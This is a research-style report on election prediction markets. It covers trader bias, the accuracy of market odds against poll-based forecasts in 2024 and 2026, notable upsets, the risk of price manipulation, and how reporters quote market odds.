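Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, are more cautious about skill. They analysed 588 million trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Traders who had a good month were only modestly more likely to have another, and the researchers warn that this may reflect which traders remain in the sample. Successful traders mostly posted standing offers and waited, while unsuccessful ones accepted whatever price was available. Traders can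 profit from posting offers without knowing anything about an election, so concentrated profits are weak evidence that the winners made prices more accurate.

The study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues supports the marginal-trader hypothesis more directly because it links a particular group's orders to later prices and outcomes. But it covers all kinds of events, and someone who reacts first to a football injury or a company's results may have no advantage in an election, which offers few chances to learn from mistakes.

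Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026), in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, analyzed the records of 3.1 million Polymarket wallets. The top 1% of wallets accounted for 79.2% of all trading. They picked out wallets that had bought contracts on only Trump or only Harris in September 2024 and recorded what else those wallets traded in October. They then compared the largest 5% of buyers, who had each spent at least $2,788, with the smallest 5%, who had each spent no more than $1.09.

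Large Trump and Harris buyers spread their money across other subjects more similarly than small buyers did. On a scale where 0 means identical spending and 1 means no overlap, the difference between the candidates' supporters was 0.07 for large buyers and 0.28 for small ones. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues had expected large investors to behave more alike because bias costs them more. Four of their six comparisons were statistically significant, but the one based on dollars could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

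The finding is of little use for judging bias in election odds. Two people who both trade sport and cryptocurrency can still bet out of loyalty, one on Trump and the other on Harris. The study selected wallets by the candidate they had bought, so it can't show whether politics influenced that choice. The researchers say that the groups do not measure political affiliation.

### Have bettors overpaid for one party since 1880?

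A long record of prices can reveal a shared bias that the Kalshi data would miss. If traders persistently favoured Republicans, buying every Republican contract would lose money over the years, whatever the traders' ages or addresses. Zitzewitz (2026), in *Are Prediction Markets Politically Biased?*, studied returns from 1880 to 2025. According to Crane and Strumpf, he could not detect overpricing of candidates on either the left or the right. Nor did he detect any in recent elections that depended on a candidate's demographic traits.

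This is the best evidence against a permanent lean, because it doesn't depend on one winner or one exchange's records. But there have been too few elections to reveal a modest bias. If all 37 presidential elections from 1880 to 2024 had been close, a contract's payoff would typically have differed from its fair price by about 50 cents, so the average difference would have a margin of error of around 16 cents in either direction. A steady 5-cent bias could easily go unnoticed. State and local races add information, but races in the same year often share the same polling error.

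Biases towards different parties can also cancel out in an average over many years. Traders might overprice a Republican in one decade and a Democrat in another, as the kind of person who bets on elections changes. Intrade's prices leaned towards Mitt Romney in 2012, apparently because of one trader. Zitzewitz's result is compatible with errors like that as long as they don't always help the same party.

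### Where bias could still get in

Small markets are the most exposed to this bias, because there may be nobody waiting to sell to a candidate's supporters. Free Systems' *Building the truth machine* reports that for the vast majority of political contracts, the gap between the best bid and the best offer exceeds 20% of their midpoint. For a contract with a midpoint of 50 cents, that means bids at 45 or lower and offers at 55 or higher. If the true chance is 50% and a supporter buys at 55, the last trade overstates the chance by 5 points, but a trader who corrected it by selling immediately at 45 would expect to lose money. The post adds that thin markets aren't always less accurate, since some attract no new money because their prices are already right.

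Betting limits have a similar effect because they keep neutral money out, and they may account for some of the odd prices that critics blame on partisan bettors. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* argues that the 2020 presidential markets "showed clear signs of irrationality". But according to Crane and Strumpf, a trader who followed the polling site FiveThirtyEight that year would have beaten PredictIt only on near-certain contracts. PredictIt's fees and limits had held those prices below $1, so the mispricing didn't necessarily come from partisan loyalty.

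In large markets without betting limits, a rich trader with partisan judgement can bias the price. The marginal-trader hypothesis assumes that the people with the most money at stake are neutral, but they may not be. In the simulation by Smart and colleagues, a rich bettor's bias distorted the price in proportion to his share of the money. Over the final month of the 2024 campaign, Trump's price averaged 59.5 cents on Polymarket, 2.4 cents above Kalshi's and one to two cents above Betfair's and the bookmakers'. The French trader's purchases may explain part of that difference. If prices elsewhere followed Polymarket's, his full effect was larger than the difference suggests.

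Traders who rely on the same sources can all be wrong without any partisan motive. On the eve of Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor in August 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning, but David Crowley won. The odds had agreed with the polls (Grigera Naón 2026, *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*). One upset is weak evidence of a flaw in the markets, but if the polls did mislead the traders, a representative crowd reading the same polls would have made the same mistake.

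If traders relied on the same politically slanted source, it would bias the price in the direction of its slant, and comparing Republican and Democratic neighbourhoods would not detect the bias. Trading records from several elections won by different parties could show whether the heaviest traders keep overpaying for the same side, but the Kalshi records cover only one election.

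## How accurate have election odds been?

Near the end of a campaign, odds in the largest markets have been at least as accurate as forecasts built from polls. For most of the 2026 midterm race they were no more accurate, and in small contests odds have sometimes been less accurate. The scored prices provide less evidence than the same number of independent results would, because one national swing can decide dozens of races at once.

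### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A 62% forecast scores (1 − 0.62)², or 0.144, if the event happens and 0.62², or 0.384, if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so anyone can get that score on a two-way race without knowing anything about the race.

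If an event's true chance is *q*, a forecast of *p* scores on average

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for misjudging the chance. It is zero when the forecast matches the true chance (*p* = *q*), so nobody can improve their expected score by exaggerating. Modest errors add little, and a forecast that is 10 percentage points off adds only 0.01 to the expected score.

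Calibration is a different test, which checks whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Suppose Democrats win 50 of 100 races. A forecaster who gives the Democrat 50% in every race is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A second forecaster gives 90% to 50 Democrats, of whom 45 win, and 10% to the other 50, of whom five win. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.09, because the forecasts separate likely winners from likely losers.

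Prices can also be well calibrated overall when individual errors cancel out. If half of the contracts priced at 60 cents have a true chance of 50% and the other half 70%, about 60% of them will pay out and the prices will look accurate, even though each is off by 10 points.

### Why one presidential race cannot rank forecasters

No one can observe the true chance of an election result, so forecasters have to be compared on outcomes, and a single outcome is mostly luck. Suppose the true chance is 62%, and one forecaster says 62% while another says 50%. The better forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.106 lower if the event happens and 0.134 higher if it doesn't. The average advantage is 0.0144 per race. It would take about 260 independent races for that advantage to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out luck.

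Accuracy scores for the 2024 presidential race depended heavily on who won. Crane and Strumpf give Polymarket an average daily score of 0.166 over the last month of the campaign and the three leading poll-based models 0.241 to 0.252, where lower is better. If Kamala Harris had won, the same Polymarket prices would have scored about 0.356 and the same models 0.25 to 0.26. The exchanges without betting caps gave Trump a higher chance than the models did throughout the month, so the result alone determined which group scored better. Averaging over 30 days doesn't remove this dependence, because all 30 scores compare a forecast with the same outcome.

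Adding the battleground states gives less new evidence than it seems to. Trump won all seven, and a polling error in one was likely to appear in the others. If the errors in *n* races have a correlation of *r* with one another, the races are worth about

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, seven states count as 1.75. Even a hundred states would count as only about two.

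Polymarket and Kalshi forecast every state correctly in 2024, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than the "near-infallible reputation" that Grigera Naón says it earned them. If the favourite in each battleground had a 60% chance and the states were independent, all seven favourites would have won less than 3% of the time. That outcome is much more likely if the state results are correlated, but then it amounts to one or two correct calls. Kalshi's average score in Michigan was 0.281, worse than a coin flip, which implies that its traders had Trump slightly behind there for much of the month.

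### Markets against models in 2024

Crane and Strumpf scored each contest on the days Kalshi listed it between October 7 and Election Day. The models in the table come from Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin, FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist*.

| Forecaster | Presidency | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
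| Betfair | 0.176 | 0.191 | – | – |
| British bookmakers | 0.179 | 0.195 | – | – |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| *The Economist* | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

The Senate column is the fairest comparison of markets and models. Democrats won some of the close races, including Michigan and Wisconsin, so a forecaster could not do well just by favouring Republicans. The exchanges still came first, but they led FiveThirtyEight by only 0.004, compared with at least 0.067 in the presidential race. Most of the markets' apparent advantage in 2024 therefore comes from one event, Trump's victory.

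FiveThirtyEight's model was clearly more accurate than Kalshi in the House districts. Kalshi scored 0.241 (lower is better), barely better than a coin flip, and beat FiveThirtyEight in only four of the 24 districts. Kalshi opened these contracts six days before the election, and they drew $236,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. FiveThirtyEight also did better on which party would control the House, scoring 0.233 against 0.261 for Polymarket and 0.264 for Kalshi. Crane and Strumpf blame the small amounts of money, though they accept that six days is too short to rule out a bad week. If they are right, the 2026 midterm markets could have the same problem, because most of those the Anti-Corruption Data Collective counted in August 2026 were just as small.

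Crane and Strumpf also tested whether a trader could have made money on Kalshi by following a model. Each day, the hypothetical trader bought one contract on whichever side had a higher probability in the model than Kalshi's price implied. In the presidential race, the trader would have lost between 92 and 100 cents of every dollar staked with any of the three models. In the House districts, a trader following FiveThirtyEight would have earned 58 cents per dollar.

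The large presidential losses all reflect a single result, Trump's victory. A trader who followed *The Economist* bought a Harris contract every day, and all of them became worthless on the same night. The trader who did best against Kalshi followed Polymarket, which gave Trump the highest chance of winning, and the other traders' profits rose roughly in line with the chance their sources gave him.

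Agreement among exchanges adds little evidence that their odds were accurate, because traders on each could see the others' prices. The scores show that the exchanges were not obviously worse than the models in any contest that attracted large sums. This refutes critics who said the odds were worthless, but it doesn't establish that markets beat models in general.

### A harsher verdict on the same election

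Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They analysed more than 2,500 political contracts, with about $2.4 billion of trading, on four exchanges over the last five weeks of the same campaign. By their count, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. That nearly reverses the ranking in the presidential race, where Polymarket came first and PredictIt trailed the other markets.

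The two studies measured accuracy differently. Crane and Strumpf averaged squared errors over a month for forecasts of who would win. The percentages in the revised version of *Prediction Markets?* cover eve-of-election prices in all active political markets, including many on more obscure questions. Clinton and Huang also compared exchanges with one another, whereas Crane and Strumpf mainly compared markets with poll-based models.

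A count of correct calls also depends heavily on which questions an exchange lists. If 67 cents is exactly the right price for a contract, the favoured side should lose a third of the time. An exchange that listed only such contracts would get 67% right with perfect odds, while one that listed mostly safe seats could reach 93% with mediocre odds. PredictIt may therefore lead because it listed easier questions. When Crane and Strumpf compared exchanges on identical contests and days, PredictIt scored worse than Kalshi on the presidency and on Georgia and Wisconsin, and about the same on two Senate races.

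In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, Kalshi spokesman Jack Such said the study "completely misunderstands prediction markets". He said that calibration was the true measure of accuracy and that Kalshi's was almost perfect. He was right that a count of correct calls is a poor test of probabilities. But good calibration doesn't rule out errors that cancel out, and a record pooled over all kinds of events doesn't show how accurate the election contracts were.

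Clinton replied that accuracy was not really the paper's point. Its stronger evidence concerns efficiency. By the demanding definition in *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004), a market is efficient if no combination of polls or other available information would improve on its forecast. That information includes past prices, so yesterday's price change should not help predict today's. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, which failed this test, a rise one day tended to be followed by a fall the next. Daily price changes on different exchanges had little relation to each other, even for the same contract. Arbitrage opportunities peaked in the last two weeks before the election, when the most money and news were available. Contracts on a Democratic win by 6 to 7 points and on a Republican win by the same margin sometimes rose together, although both could not happen.

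Clinton concluded that traders were reacting largely to one another. But some of the reversals may have occurred because the last trade of the day is sometimes at the bid and sometimes at the offer, which moves the closing price up and down even when nobody's opinion changes. This effect is largest in lightly traded markets, and the study included many of them. It can't easily explain the differences between exchanges on the main presidential contract.

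Inefficiency of this kind barely affects the Brier score. If the true chance is 60% and the price jumps between 58 and 62 cents, the expected score is only 0.0004 worse than if the price had stayed at 60. So the markets could have been erratic, as Clinton and Huang argue, and still fairly accurate on average, as Crane and Strumpf argue.

#### Two misleading yardsticks

Some comparisons from 2024 don't test the accuracy of a probability. In *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, Saiegh used stock option prices to estimate Trump's chance of winning at 57.7% on the eve of the vote. He called this remarkably close to the outcome because Trump won 57.99% of the electoral votes. But a candidate's share of the electoral votes isn't his chance of winning, and a forecaster who had been certain of Trump's victory would have looked badly wrong by this standard. By the Brier score, where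 lower is better, the options estimate scored 0.179 and Polymarket's final price of 62.65% scored 0.140.

*Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* found that Polymarket outperformed the polls, especially in swing states. However, it compared Polymarket's probabilities with the vote shares in polls, which measure different things. A candidate who leads a poll 49% to 47% may have a 60% chance of winning. A fair test would compare market prices with a model that turns polls into probabilities, as Crane and Strumpf did.

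Saiegh's figures are more useful for showing how much the odds swung. In the last month, Trump's price ranged from 50 to 67 cents on Polymarket and from 49 to 64 on Kalshi, while options-based estimates stayed between 50% and 59%. Two days before the vote, Trump had dropped to 51% on Kalshi and Harris had taken the lead on PredictIt, where her price had been 42 cents a week earlier (Ma, 2024, *Prediction markets suddenly shift away from Trump as campaign enters final stretch*). Kalshi's price was back near 59 cents on the eve of the election. It is hard to think of news that would justify both moves.

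### The upsets of 2026

Several favourites lost in 2026, and commentators began to ask whether the odds had been any good.

| Contest | The favourite's odds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Republican primary, Kentucky's 4th District, May | Thomas Massie, about 75% on Kalshi | Lost to Ed Gallrein |
| Los Angeles mayoral primary, June | Spencer Pratt, about 75% to reach the runoff | Finished third |
| Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, August | Francesca Hong, about 95% | Lost to David Crowley by less than half a point |
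| Presidential runoff in Brazil, October 25 | Flávio Bolsonaro, about 80% | Lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva |
| Parliamentary election in Serbia, October 25 | President Aleksandar Vučić's list, 66% to 70% in the last days | Lost to the Student List, 39% to 53% |

After Wisconsin, Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara wrote, "5% is not 0%." The Irish Times made the same defence in its headline, *Lula's shock election victory in Brazil does not prove betting markets failed* (2026). The defence is correct because upsets happen even when odds are accurate. A list of upsets is not evidence of bad odds unless it also gives the number of favourites who won.

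But an upset at 95% is still some evidence against the odds. A sceptic might believe that favourites priced at 95% win only 75% of the time. Hong's defeat was five times as likely on that view as on Kalshi's, and a few more such results would make Kalshi's view hard to believe. The defence that one upset proves little also works only for companies that are equally modest about their successes. Polymarket deleted a post on X boasting that Hong had a 96% chance.

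Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy* tracks 6,810 electoral markets on Kalshi and Polymarket. One day before the vote, their combined Brier score was 0.08, and in elections that both exchanges covered, the favourite won 85.9% of the time. The Brier score can't be compared with the 2024 figures above, because it mixes close races with foregone conclusions. About one favourite in seven lost, so critics can find upsets to cite in any busy election year.

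#### Brazil and Serbia

Brazil is the most troubling case, because traders moved well away from the polls and were wrong. Bolsonaro surprised pollsters in the first round on October 4, taking 47% to Lula's 45% (Harrison and Leme, *Poll Tracker*). The next day, his odds of winning were 85% on Polymarket and 82% on Kalshi (Petrov, *What Prediction Markets Say About Brazil’s Runoff*, 2026). Yet one poll three days before the runoff had the candidates tied, and another published on the eve of the vote had him ahead by one point.

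An 80% chance is hard to justify from those polls. If the final margin typically differs from the polls' by about 5 points, a candidate needs an expected lead of about 4 points to have an 80% chance. Traders were in effect assuming that the polls would underrate Bolsonaro again, by 3 or 4 points. Lula won with 51.79% of valid votes, a lead of 3.6 points, so the polls missed by an ordinary amount but underrated Lula instead. A forecaster who had said 50% would have scored 0.25, while the markets scored 0.64.

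The Bloomberg columnist Jonathan Levin pointed to the makeup of the traders and the low trading volume, according to 张's summary in *1300亿美元财富一日蒸发，预测市场80%胜率翻车*. Brazil's finance ministry had blocked access to both exchanges in April, so few of the people setting the price can have been Brazilian. Bolsonaro's odds rose from 64% to 80% between the two rounds on less than $32 million of Polymarket trading. The whole Brazilian contest drew about $249 million there, compared with $3.7 billion for the 2024 US presidential race.

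Polymarket trader FhantomBets later said that professionals had put Lula's chance at 30% to 40% and that small bettors had inflated Bolsonaro's price, according to EconoTimes' *FhantomBets Said Professional Traders Rated Lula’s Runoff Chance at 30% to 40%* (2026). If so, the professionals could buy Lula contracts for about 20 cents that they valued at 30 to 40. Either they had too little money or confidence to push the price up to their estimate, or the claim partly reflects hindsight. Nobody has produced evidence of deliberate manipulation. Lula's price had been as low as 13.5% just after the first round, and Rybaltowski (2026), in *Surprise win by Lula in Brazil not indicative of larger prediction market*, wrote that it rose by only a few points before the runoff.

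Prediction markets favoured the losing side in Serbia, but less strongly than in Wisconsin and never near 90% in the final days. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) nevertheless quotes *The Wall Street Journal* grouping Serbia with Brazil and Wisconsin as elections that ran "as high as 90% for one candidate". Kalshi had Vučić's list at 66% three days before the vote, according to The Rio Times' *Serbia Votes Sunday After Student Protests* (2026). Caldero's *Serbia Final Polls Split Before Sunday Vote* (2026) reported that Polymarket had it at about 70% a day later, while one of the last polls had the ruling list up by 7 points and another had the students up by 2. By the afternoon of election day, the two lists were neck and neck on Polymarket, according to Morina's *Lista e studentëve dhe Vuçiqi kokë më kokë në garën online* (2026). The students won by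 more than 13 points, a margin that both polls missed badly.

### The midterms

The exchanges presented the midterms as their chance to replace pollsters. They argued that voters are "more truthful with money on the line", in Politico's words, which Political Wire's *Prediction Markets’ Credibility ‘On the Line’ in Midterms* (2026) quoted a week before the vote. Afterwards, Kalshi and Polymarket celebrated their accuracy, while experts pointed to surprise winners that the odds had missed, according to Fraser's *What prediction markets told us about the midterm election* (2026).

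Early press assessments mostly counted correct calls. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, wrote that the markets had largely outperformed late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. Laidlaw (2026), in *As polls faltered, prediction markets knew a blue wave was coming*, found that most of the bettors' choices were right. Neither finding is surprising. Most congressional seats are safe for one party, so picking the obvious favourite gives a high success rate, and a few "key races" chosen after the event can favour either markets or polls. The results of the close races were also linked by a strong national swing to the Democrats.

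A *New York Times* analysis compared prediction market odds with forecasts that turn polls and other indicators into probabilities. It found that for most of the race, prediction markets "performed no better than election forecasts", according to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). The markets did better as Election Day approached and the forecasts and polls became stale.

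That is a modest result for the markets, since traders could have matched the forecasts' accuracy by copying them for free. For most of the campaign, then, the millions of dollars in bets seem to have added little. The result is still better than critics of the odds would have predicted. If partisan or rich traders had been pushing prices far from the real chances across many races, the markets should have done worse than the forecasts.

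### Do markets just repeat the polls?

If traders only followed polls, the odds would add no information to them. Wisconsin fits that theory, since the polls and the markets both favored Hong. After her defeat, Nate Silver said that people should stop treating prediction markets "as magic" and that they were not a good substitute for polls. He is certainly right that the markets depend on polls, because traders would have much less information without them.

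Traders' odds often differ from the polls. In the Texas Democratic primary for the Senate in March 2026, an average of polls had Jasmine Crockett ahead of James Talarico for nearly the whole campaign. *Prediction Markets Picked Texas Democratic Primary Winner But Missed on GOP Race* (Lovinger, 2026) reported that traders put Crockett's chances below 40% within a week of her entering the race and kept them there for much of it. Talarico won. According to the headline, the markets got the Republican race on the same day wrong. In 2024, traders gave Trump a better chance than the models did, and he won. In 2026, they gave Bolsonaro a better chance than the polls suggested, and he lost. Traders plainly add their own judgement, but a few famous cases can't show whether it usually helps.

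Prediction market prices are sometimes unaffected by a forecasting model's quirks. Silver's model assumed Harris would get a temporary bounce after the Democratic convention in August 2024, so it lowered her polling numbers by one or two points. Her polls stayed flat, and because of the adjustment, Trump's chances in the model drifted up for two weeks and then back down. Crane and Strumpf found no matching movement in any market price.

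The clearest advantage markets have over polls is speed. UCLA Anderson Review notes that a poll takes days to conduct and publish, whereas traders respond within minutes to a debate or an economic report. Speed matters most in the last days of a campaign, when few new polls appear, which probably explains why the *Times* found that the markets pulled ahead then.

Betting odds keep updating on election night as votes are counted, after polling has ended. In 2024 the average across five betting markets put Trump's chance of winning above 95% by about 12:45am, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Big Win for Prediction Markets*. The results service Decision Desk HQ declared him the winner at 1:21am, and the Associated Press did so at 5:34am. The comparison favors the markets a little, because a news agency waits until it is practically certain, while a price of 95 cents implies a 1 in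 20 chance of being wrong. Still, anyone following the odds had a good idea of the result hours before the Associated Press announced it.

Averaging the market price with a good forecast helps improve an estimate made weeks before a vote. The Brier score of the average equals the mean of the two Brier scores minus a quarter of the squared gap between the two probabilities. If the market price is 70% and the forecast is 50%, the average of 60% scores 0.01 better than the mean of the two scores, whoever wins. The average can still score worse than whichever of the two was closer, but nobody knows in advance which one that will be.

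### Why a good score can hide a distorted price

Accuracy figures can't settle the accusations of manipulation, because short distortions barely change an average. Suppose a candidate's true chance is 60% and someone holds the price at 70 cents for two days in a month. This would worsen the market's expected accuracy score by 0.01 on each of those days, or by less than 0.001 when averaged over the month. The gap between Polymarket's and Kalshi's scores in the 2024 presidential race was almost 30 times that monthly average. Even a 10-point distortion lasting the whole month would be undetectable in the score for one race, since luck affects the score far more.

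Researchers who sample prices once a day can miss a distortion. For state and Senate contests on Polymarket, Crane and Strumpf used the price at 7pm Eastern time each day. If someone pushed up a Senate candidate's odds at noon and they fell back by late afternoon, screenshots of the false price might spread widely, but the price would not appear in the study's data.

Calibration can also miss manipulation, especially when some prices are pushed up and others down. In the Manifold experiment, researchers pushed markets in both directions by equal amounts. The false prices lasted for weeks, but the errors would largely have cancelled out in a pooled record.

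A distortion can even improve an exchange's accuracy score if it favours the eventual winner. Polymarket had the best presidential score of 2024, and one French trader had spent tens of millions of dollars there on Trump. Any part of its higher Trump price that came from his buying improved its score once Trump won. On Intrade in 2012, the trader who propped up Mitt Romney's odds made that exchange's score worse because Romney lost.

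## Do market odds shape news coverage and voters' behaviour?

Distorting a price for an afternoon hardly changes a market's accuracy score, but it could still matter if a news programme quotes the price and voters act on it. News articles quote a market's odds more often after its price jumps, though the jump may not be the reason. There is less evidence about voters. Odds and forecasts change what people believe about a race, but experiments have found little effect on turnout, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on donors.

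Critics fear that a trader will move a price, a newsroom will quote it, and voters, donors or campaigns will react. The evidence is strongest for the first step, since researchers have moved prices on purpose in hundreds of small markets and the effect often lasted for weeks. In busy markets, most deliberate price changes fade within hours, so a manipulator there needs someone to quote the price quickly.

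### How the odds reached the newsroom

American newspapers followed election betting closely more than a century ago. In 1905 *The Washington Post* wrote that ordinary voters "depend slavishly on the opinions of men who make a business of wagering", in a passage that Free Systems quotes. Some newsrooms now have contracts with an exchange to use its prices in their coverage.

CNN signed Kalshi's first major news partnership in December 2025, according to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025), and its journalists can use the data on television, online and on social media. CNBC signed with Kalshi two days later. In January 2026 Polymarket made an exclusive deal with Dow Jones that covers *The Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's*, MarketWatch and *Investor's Business Daily*, as Gaming Intelligence's *Dow Jones enters prediction markets with Polymarket* reported. Fox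 signed with Kalshi in March. On September 30 CBS News said it would show Kalshi's live prices beside its own polling in its midterm coverage, according to *Most Americans oppose election betting* (Sataua, 2026).

CNN pays Kalshi no licensing fee, and their deal bars the network from using rival exchanges' data. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, told reporters that waiving the fee was part of his effort to make prediction markets a mainstream source of information (Legal Sports Report's *Kalshi Partners With CNN, Hits $11B Valuation*). So the exchange gains credibility and publicity, and CNN gets constantly changing numbers that suit live television.

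Most people who see these odds are not traders. Only 7% of the 4,506 American adults whom Ipsos surveyed in the autumn of 2026 had ever bet money on a prediction market. Viewers are unlikely to know how much money traders have bet unless the broadcaster tells them. *CNN and CNBC promote gambling to make a cheap buck* quotes a *New Yorker* description of the CNN analyst Harry Enten praising betting odds on air without mentioning that traders had bet only several hundred thousand dollars on that market.

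Showing odds next to polls can also make one piece of evidence look like two. The political scientist Brian Schaffner, who helps run a large national election survey, describes prediction markets as "downstream from polling" in Tufts Now's *Could Prediction Markets Replace Election Polling* (2026). If traders buy because of a poll, the resulting odds mostly repeat the poll's information.

### Do reporters quote a market more after its price jumps?

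Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, tested the second step by matching trades to news articles from 2024 and 2025. They used 173.7 million Polymarket trades and 6,990 English-language articles that mentioned a prediction exchange. They found 1,582 sentences quoting market odds in those articles and could tie 918 of them to a particular market. A language model did the first sorting, and two people who couldn't see its answers then checked 303 of the sentences and confirmed about 98%.

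They then looked for "dislocations", price moves of at least five percentage points during a burst of one-sided trading. A burst counted if net buying or selling was in the top tenth for that market over the previous 30 days. They left out the last 48 hours before a market's resolution, when prices move quickly towards 0 or 100 anyway. This gave 44,976 dislocations in 9,590 markets.

Ibrahim and Zaki measured what share of the articles that seemed to be about a market's question quoted its odds, because a plain count of articles would rise whenever the subject was in the news. They compared weeks with a jump to ordinary weeks for the same market. The share was about 33% higher after a jump, so if 15 in every 100 relevant articles normally quoted the odds, about 20 would do so afterwards. For political markets the increase was about 46%, and it appeared in both years separately. The share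 also rose in sport, finance and cryptocurrency, but not reliably in technology, culture or weather.

The direction of the result holds up well. When the researchers shuffled which weeks counted as jump weeks, keeping each topic's news calendar intact, the shuffled data almost never showed a gap as large. But its size depends on the method. When they modelled the number of quotations instead of the share, the estimated rate after a jump was about two and a half times the normal rate.

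None of this shows that the jump caused the coverage. A debate on Tuesday night can move a price within minutes and also lead to stories on Wednesday that mention the odds. Ibrahim and Zaki found that markets that jumped were quoted more than markets on the same topic in the same week that had not. That rules out a general surge of political news as the explanation, but not a single event that affects one race. In 74% of the cases with a recorded time, the first quotation came after the jump, and most of the rest fell on the same day, but reporters could still have been writing about the event that moved the price.

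The 33% increase is also from a low base, because only 3.5% of the jumps in political markets were followed by a quotation within a week.

#### Reporters quote the markets they already know

Ibrahim and Zaki modelled 16,236 jumps, comparing three features on a common scale: the size of the move, how much money usually goes with such a move, and the market's prominence, measured by how much people had traded there before. Prominence mattered most, although they had expected the biggest moves to attract the most attention. A market one standard deviation more prominent had about 84% higher odds of being quoted within three days, compared with about 17% for a move one standard deviation larger.

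So a 20-point jump in an obscure House district will probably go unreported, while a five-point move in a famous Senate race is more likely to be covered. That is somewhat reassuring, because obscure markets are the ones that a few hundred dollars can move. Coverage may also draw traders to a market, and their trading may make further coverage more likely, but the study couldn't measure this loop.

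The study also misses many of the ways odds reach the public that worry critics. Its articles come from web pages, so it leaves out odds shown on television and most screenshots on social media. It covers the period before most of the newsroom deals. Of the 630 first quotations, 613 came from outlets with no partnership, and none came from a Polymarket partner. Reporters at outlets that display live odds on their websites may well quote them after smaller moves.

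### What is an "epistemic leverage" of $455,000?

Ibrahim and Zaki combined the cost of moving a price with the chance of a quotation in an index they call epistemic leverage:

index = typical cost of a five-point move ÷ share of jumps quoted within seven days

To estimate the cost, they measured how much each market's price had moved per dollar of net buying in ordinary hours, then calculated how many dollars corresponded to a five-point move. The typical figure for political markets was $15,766. If each such move has a 3.47% chance of being quoted, or about one in 29, someone would need about 29 of them on average to get one quotation, at a total cost of about $455,000.

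They had feared that some markets might be both cheap to move and often quoted. To check, they split the jumps into five equal groups by how prominent the market was.

| Prominence of the market | Typical money behind a five-point move | Jumps quoted within seven days | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% | $933,000 |
| Second | $7,824 | 1.02% | $770,000 |
| Third | $16,573 | 1.66% | $997,000 |
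| Fourth | $25,947 | 3.88% | $669,000 |
| Highest fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% | $822,000 |

Cost and quotation both rise by a factor of 11 or 12, so the index stays between about $0.7 million and $1 million. It varies far more between topics, from $293,000 for culture to $5.58 million for sport. Politics is near the low end because reporters readily quote political odds.

The index does not show how much it would cost a manipulator to get a news story. It contains no known case of manipulation. The jumps include every sudden move, most of which probably came from news or honest bets, and the chance of a quotation is an average over all of them. If reporters quoted the odds only because a debate had made the race newsworthy, a manipulator who spent $455,000 in a quiet week would get no quotation. The index also includes quotations from reporters who saw the price after it had fallen back.

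The money needed to move a price overstates the cost of doing so, because the buyer can expect to lose only a fraction of it. The expected loss on a push from 50 to 55 cents is about 5% of the outlay, or roughly $22,000 on $455,000. Ibrahim and Zaki make the same point in general terms and add that even the full outlay is small beside what campaigns, industries and governments spend on persuasion.

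The researchers also estimated costs only for contracts with between 1,000 and 50,000 trades, so that a few very large markets would not dominate the figures. This almost certainly excludes the 2024 presidential contracts, where moving the price by one point could cost $718,000 or more. Only 43% of the contracts they examined showed a measurable link between buying and price. The paper also puts the share of all jumps that reporters quoted at 1.4%, but its breakdown by topic implies about 2.7%. This discrepancy alone could make the index wrong by a factor of two.

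The index is still useful for comparing groups of markets. It is good evidence against the idea that anyone with a few thousand dollars can reliably get manipulated odds into the news through an obscure market. It provides much less evidence about the famous races, where Ibrahim and Zaki think the real danger lies.

### Campaigns and donors

Campaigns have started to use their odds as advertising. In March 2026 Eric Swalwell, a Democratic congressman running for governor of California, told a forum, "We sit on top of every poll, every predictive market." Breen reports in *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* that he also posted a Kalshi chart showing him in the lead. Nothing suggests that anyone manipulated his price. He later suspended his campaign after allegations of sexual assault, which he denied.

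Some fear that a rich supporter could manufacture such a lead. Levy (2026), in *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers*, reports a warning from Ben Schiffrin of Better Markets that a single large bet by an outsider could turn a candidate into the front-runner. The candidate could then show the odds to donors and potential endorsers. Santa Clara University's *The Viability Trap* describes the reverse process, in which a candidate whom the market prices as a long shot gets less coverage, raises less money and becomes less visible.

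Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, offers a theory of why a price might influence even people who don't think it is accurate. A donor who likes a candidate may hold back unless other donors are going to give too. Donors can all see the same price, and they know that the others can see it, so they can coordinate around it. The price then matters because people expect others to take it seriously. The argument is plausible, and the Berlin Free Democrats evidently believed something like it when they tried to raise their own price in 1999.

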